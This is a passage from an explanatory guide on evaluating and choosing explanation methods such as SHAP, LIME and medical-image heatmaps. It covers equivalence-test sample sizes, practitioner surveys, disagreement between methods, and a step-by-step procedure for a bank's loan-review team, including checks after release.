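The methods may differ by enough to matter even if the study finds no clear winner. In the second fraud study, analysts lost slightly more revenue with TreeSHAP than with the score alone. But the 90% confidence intervals that Martin and colleagues published for the two arms imply that TreeSHAP could reduce the loss by as much as 2.4 points or increase it by as much as 3.4. A reduction of 2.4 points would recover about a quarter of the lost revenue.

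The non-inferiority test that Baer and colleagues used rules out a large difference in one direction only. To show equivalence, the team has to rule it out in both, by checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within a margin chosen in advance. With 162 people per arm, the interval is:

difference ± 1.64 × 17.3 × √(2/162) = difference ± 3.2 points

Suppose the margin is 5 points. If officers are right 75% of the time with similar past cases and 74% with SHAP, the interval runs from −2.2 to 4.2, so the methods count as equivalent and the bank can choose the cheaper one. If the difference is 3 points, the interval runs from −0.2 to 6.2, and the team can't conclude either that the methods differ or that they are equivalent.

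Showing that two methods are equivalent takes more people than many teams expect. Even if the methods are exactly equal, the team needs about 205 people per arm for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 5 points. Halving the margin quadruples that to about 820.

A wide equivalence margin requires fewer participants, but a method that doesn't help can then count as equivalent to one that does. If SHAP raises accuracy by 4 points over the control, a method with no benefit is only 4 points worse than SHAP, and the two would count as equivalent in a large enough study with a margin of 5 points. The margin therefore has to be well below the better method's gain over the control.

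## Choosing a method for deployment when no user study will be run

Many teams deploy explanations without running a user study. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Only four had tested the method in a user study. For most of the others, any benchmark they ran would have been the last test before release.

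### How practitioners choose and check methods

Of the 34 people, 18 picked their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Ten cited rigorous research. Twelve used computed scores to check the explanations, while eight either didn't check faithfulness or assumed it. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped at least moderately, though people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer.

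Interviews are less encouraging. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models and text classifiers. All of them used SHAP or LIME, and 11 said that their methods didn't meet their needs. Some struggled to compare methods because they lacked benchmarks, and others had trouble with unmaintained software. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), many interviewees doubted that explanations would win users' trust, because an explanation method can be as opaque as the model.

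### Charts that data scientists trusted too much

Popular software can mislead even people who build models for a living. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and built six common problems into the exercise. One was the same missing-value bug as in Chen and colleagues' study, which made the model's predictions jump at age 38. Participants had charts from either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM).

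On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. Only four questioned the jump at 38. One of the others couldn't explain it but decided it made sense because the chart showed it. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and several trusted the software because it was public and widely used.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds leaned towards deploying it. A bank therefore can't count on its staff to notice a bad explanation.

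### When two methods disagree about the same applicant

Using several methods doesn't solve the problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most looked at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into formulas, the simplest of which is:

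feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position.

Two methods can disagree when both are right. Take the refused applicant in the first example. If LIME recovers the lender's formula exactly, its coefficients are +2 and −3:

| Method | Income | Debts | Ranked first |
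|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −24 | −12 | Income |
| LIME | +2 | −3 | Debts |

With k = 2, feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 0.5 and rank agreement is 0. SHAP measures how far this applicant's income moved the score from the average, while LIME measures how much another £1,000 of income would change it. Multiplying LIME's coefficients by the gap between the applicant and the average gives SHAP's figures. A team should make this conversion before it counts disagreements, and should also check whether its LIME software rescales the features first.

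More complicated models can produce disagreements that no conversion removes. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on a neural network trained on criminal records. In 10 of the 15 pairs, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German credit dataset, perhaps because it has 20 features instead of seven.

In one study, 25 people were shown pairs of explanations, most of which conflicted. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient × input only 7%. Their most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their own intuition (32%) and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Relying on intuition is risky because an explanation may look wrong when the model is at fault. Of the 14 people who had encountered such disagreements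 in their own work, only two suggested resolving them with a computed score.

### What a benchmark result can justify

Benchmark results are a better basis than popularity for rejecting a method. If a method does no better than random numbers on a test that fits the team's question, the team can drop it without asking any users. Benchmarks can also reveal specific weaknesses, such as a poor result on Compare-xAI's manipulation test, if the team reads the separate results as well as the overall score. When two methods score too closely to separate, the team can reasonably choose the faster or simpler one.

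None of this is evidence that people will make better decisions. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that explanations made participants more confident but no more accurate. They advise using computed scores to debug faithfulness, not to predict how people will respond. They recommend the marginal, joint-marginal and conditional versions of SHAP for clarity, but they also list the conditional version among those that inflate confidence. A bank following their advice would do better to start with the marginal or joint-marginal version.

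### Five conditions for explanations of medical images

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out five conditions that an explanation must meet. Two of them are that doctors can understand it without technical knowledge and that it fits the way they reason about a case. A team can check both by showing doctors sketches, which takes much less work than building every method.

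When no user study will be run, the explanation must be faithful and quick to produce. It should also look more reasonable when the AI is right than when it is wrong, so that doctors can use it to spot errors.

The researchers put 16 heatmap methods through these conditions on two tasks, grading brain tumours and detecting torn cartilage in knees. One test of faithfulness deleted the most highlighted areas first and compared the damage with that from random deletion:

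gain over random = average performance with random deletion − average performance with the heatmap's order

The table shows four of the methods. "Plausibility" is how well a heatmap matched the areas that matter medically, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Gain, tumours | Gain, knees | Plausibility when AI was right (tumours) | Plausibility when AI was wrong (tumours) | Seconds per tumour heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
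| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 449 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 2,205 |
| Occlusion | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 1,713 |

No method met all five conditions. Doctors understood the heatmaps but found them only partly relevant, because a heatmap marks an area without describing what is abnormal about it. On the knee task, no method beat random deletion, and a method's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on the other. The tasks used different replacement values for deleted areas, which may explain some of the difference between tasks. Results on artificial tumours with a known right answer didn't predict the ranking on real scans either, so a team has to repeat the tests on its own model and data.

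Guided backpropagation shows why one test isn't enough. It tied for first on deletion for tumours, but its heatmaps looked almost equally reasonable whether the AI was right or wrong, and it drew much the same outlines for a scrambled network. Occlusion separated right from wrong predictions best on average, but the two groups overlapped too much for a doctor to tell from a single heatmap whether the prediction was right.

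Jin and colleagues concluded that none of the 16 methods was fit for clinical use. But they set no numerical threshold for faithfulness and accept that the required level may depend on the task. A hospital that only graded tumours could have approved several methods based on the same deletion results.

### Software that runs the tests

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares eight feature-attribution methods for text classifiers. It scores their faithfulness, complexity and plausibility (here, overlap with the words people marked as reasons). On film reviews, DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, Integrated Gradients on complexity and SHAP on plausibility. The researchers advise users to choose by the property that matters most for their task. Choosing by plausibility would be risky for a team that wants to catch errors, because familiar-looking reasons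 can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

Twenty people tried EvalxNLP and rated its usability and their satisfaction with it, and the average score on every question was above 3 out of 5. The ratings suggest that people can use the software but don't show whether the methods it ranks highly help anyone make decisions.

After that test, the researchers added a language model that turns the scores into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written accounts of SHAP values on five measures of usefulness and concluded that they encourage trust without helping people decide. A bank should therefore test the text separately from the chart it describes.

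### A procedure for the loan-review team

Suppose the loan-review team loses its budget for a user study. It can still take six steps:

1. Run the tests on the bank's own model and recent borderline applications, with the software version it will install.
2. Apply thresholds that it fixed beforehand for faithfulness, stability and speed.
3. Compare the remaining methods' explanations of the same applications.
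4. Watch about five officers use the leading method.
5. Have the same officers work with the model's score alone.
6. Keep checking after release.

*Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, a summary of a 2026 guide for radiology, recommends a similar order, checking technical robustness first and then the fit with the task and users. Passing a stability test isn't enough, because some methods in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gave consistent heatmaps that matched the lesion poorly.

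Five officers are too few to measure a small gain in accuracy, but they can reveal a common misreading:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a third of officers would misread the display, watching five of them use it has an 87% chance of revealing the problem. If one in ten would, the chance is 41%. The team should ask officers to say what each bar means, since few participants in Kaur and colleagues' study could accurately describe the charts they were shown.

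For the fifth step, each officer could review 20 past loans with explanations and 20 others with the score alone. That gives 100 decisions per condition. At about 75% accuracy, the margin of error for the difference is about 12 percentage points, so the comparison would detect only a large drop in accuracy. It would also show whether explanations slow the officers down.

### If the last two methods agree

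Suppose two methods remain after the tests: SHAP, with a sample of all applicants as its baseline, and one version of LIME. The team converts LIME's coefficients and then compares the two methods' top four reasons on 1,000 past applications, because a refusal letter should rarely list more than four.

If average feature agreement is 0.95 and the signs nearly always match, officers will see almost the same reasons with either method. The team can choose SHAP because the version for decision trees is fast and, with a fixed baseline sample, always gives the same reasons for the same application. Agreement doesn't prove that the reasons are right, because both methods run the model on altered records and can both miss behaviour that occurs only on real ones.

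### If they disagree

If average feature agreement is 0.5, two of the four reasons typically differ. Another deletion test may not show which method is better, because the method that scores best can depend on how the test changes the features. The team has to decide which question its officers need answered.

An officer deciding whether to overrule a low score needs to know what set this applicant apart from others, and SHAP measures that. LIME's estimate of what a small change would do could help an officer correcting a detail on the phone, but that officer can enter the correction and see the new score. The team therefore has a reason other than popularity to choose SHAP. It should record that SHAP and LIME disagreed, so that nobody later presents SHAP's list as the only correct one.

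*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare officers some confusion, but it means replacing the model, and the extra agreement wouldn't show that the explanations help anyone.

### Showing officers no explanation

The team should leave explanations off the officers' screen if officers misread them or make worse decisions with them, or if the team can't say which question an explanation should answer. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), participants rated heatmaps 2.73 on average for understandability, compared with 3.24 for no explanation and 3.67 for a simple box around the suspicious area. They also rated heatmaps significantly worse than no explanation for speed. These ratings are opinions and don't measure how well participants diagnosed, but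 they are a reason not to assume that an explanation is harmless.

The money might be better spent on improving the model. In Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' study, the size of the error in the model's score affected people's accuracy far more than the choice of SHAP version did.

An American bank that doesn't show its officers explanations must still give refused applicants accurate reasons. It could calculate SHAP values after the officer has decided and use them for the part of the letter about the model's score. That way, the values couldn't affect the decision. For the letter, they mainly need to be faithful to the model, which the team has already tested.

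### Checks after release

If the bank does deploy an explanation, it can hide the explanation for a random tenth of borderline applications and compare how often officers overrule the model with and without it. If there are 1,000 borderline applications a month and officers overrule the model on about 12% of them, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 percentage points after one month and 2 after a year.

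If officers who see explanations start overruling the model much less often, they may trust it too much, or they may have stopped overruling it when it is right. Repayment records would help tell these apart, but they take months or years to arrive, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Having officers review a few past loans with known outcomes each month would give an earlier warning.

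The bank should also rerun its tests whenever it retrains the model or updates the software, because a method that barely passes a threshold on one version of the model could fail on the next. Jin and colleagues trained their tumour model five times, changing only the random starting values. Integrated Gradients beat random deletion by 0.18 on average, but the standard deviation across the five models was 0.12.
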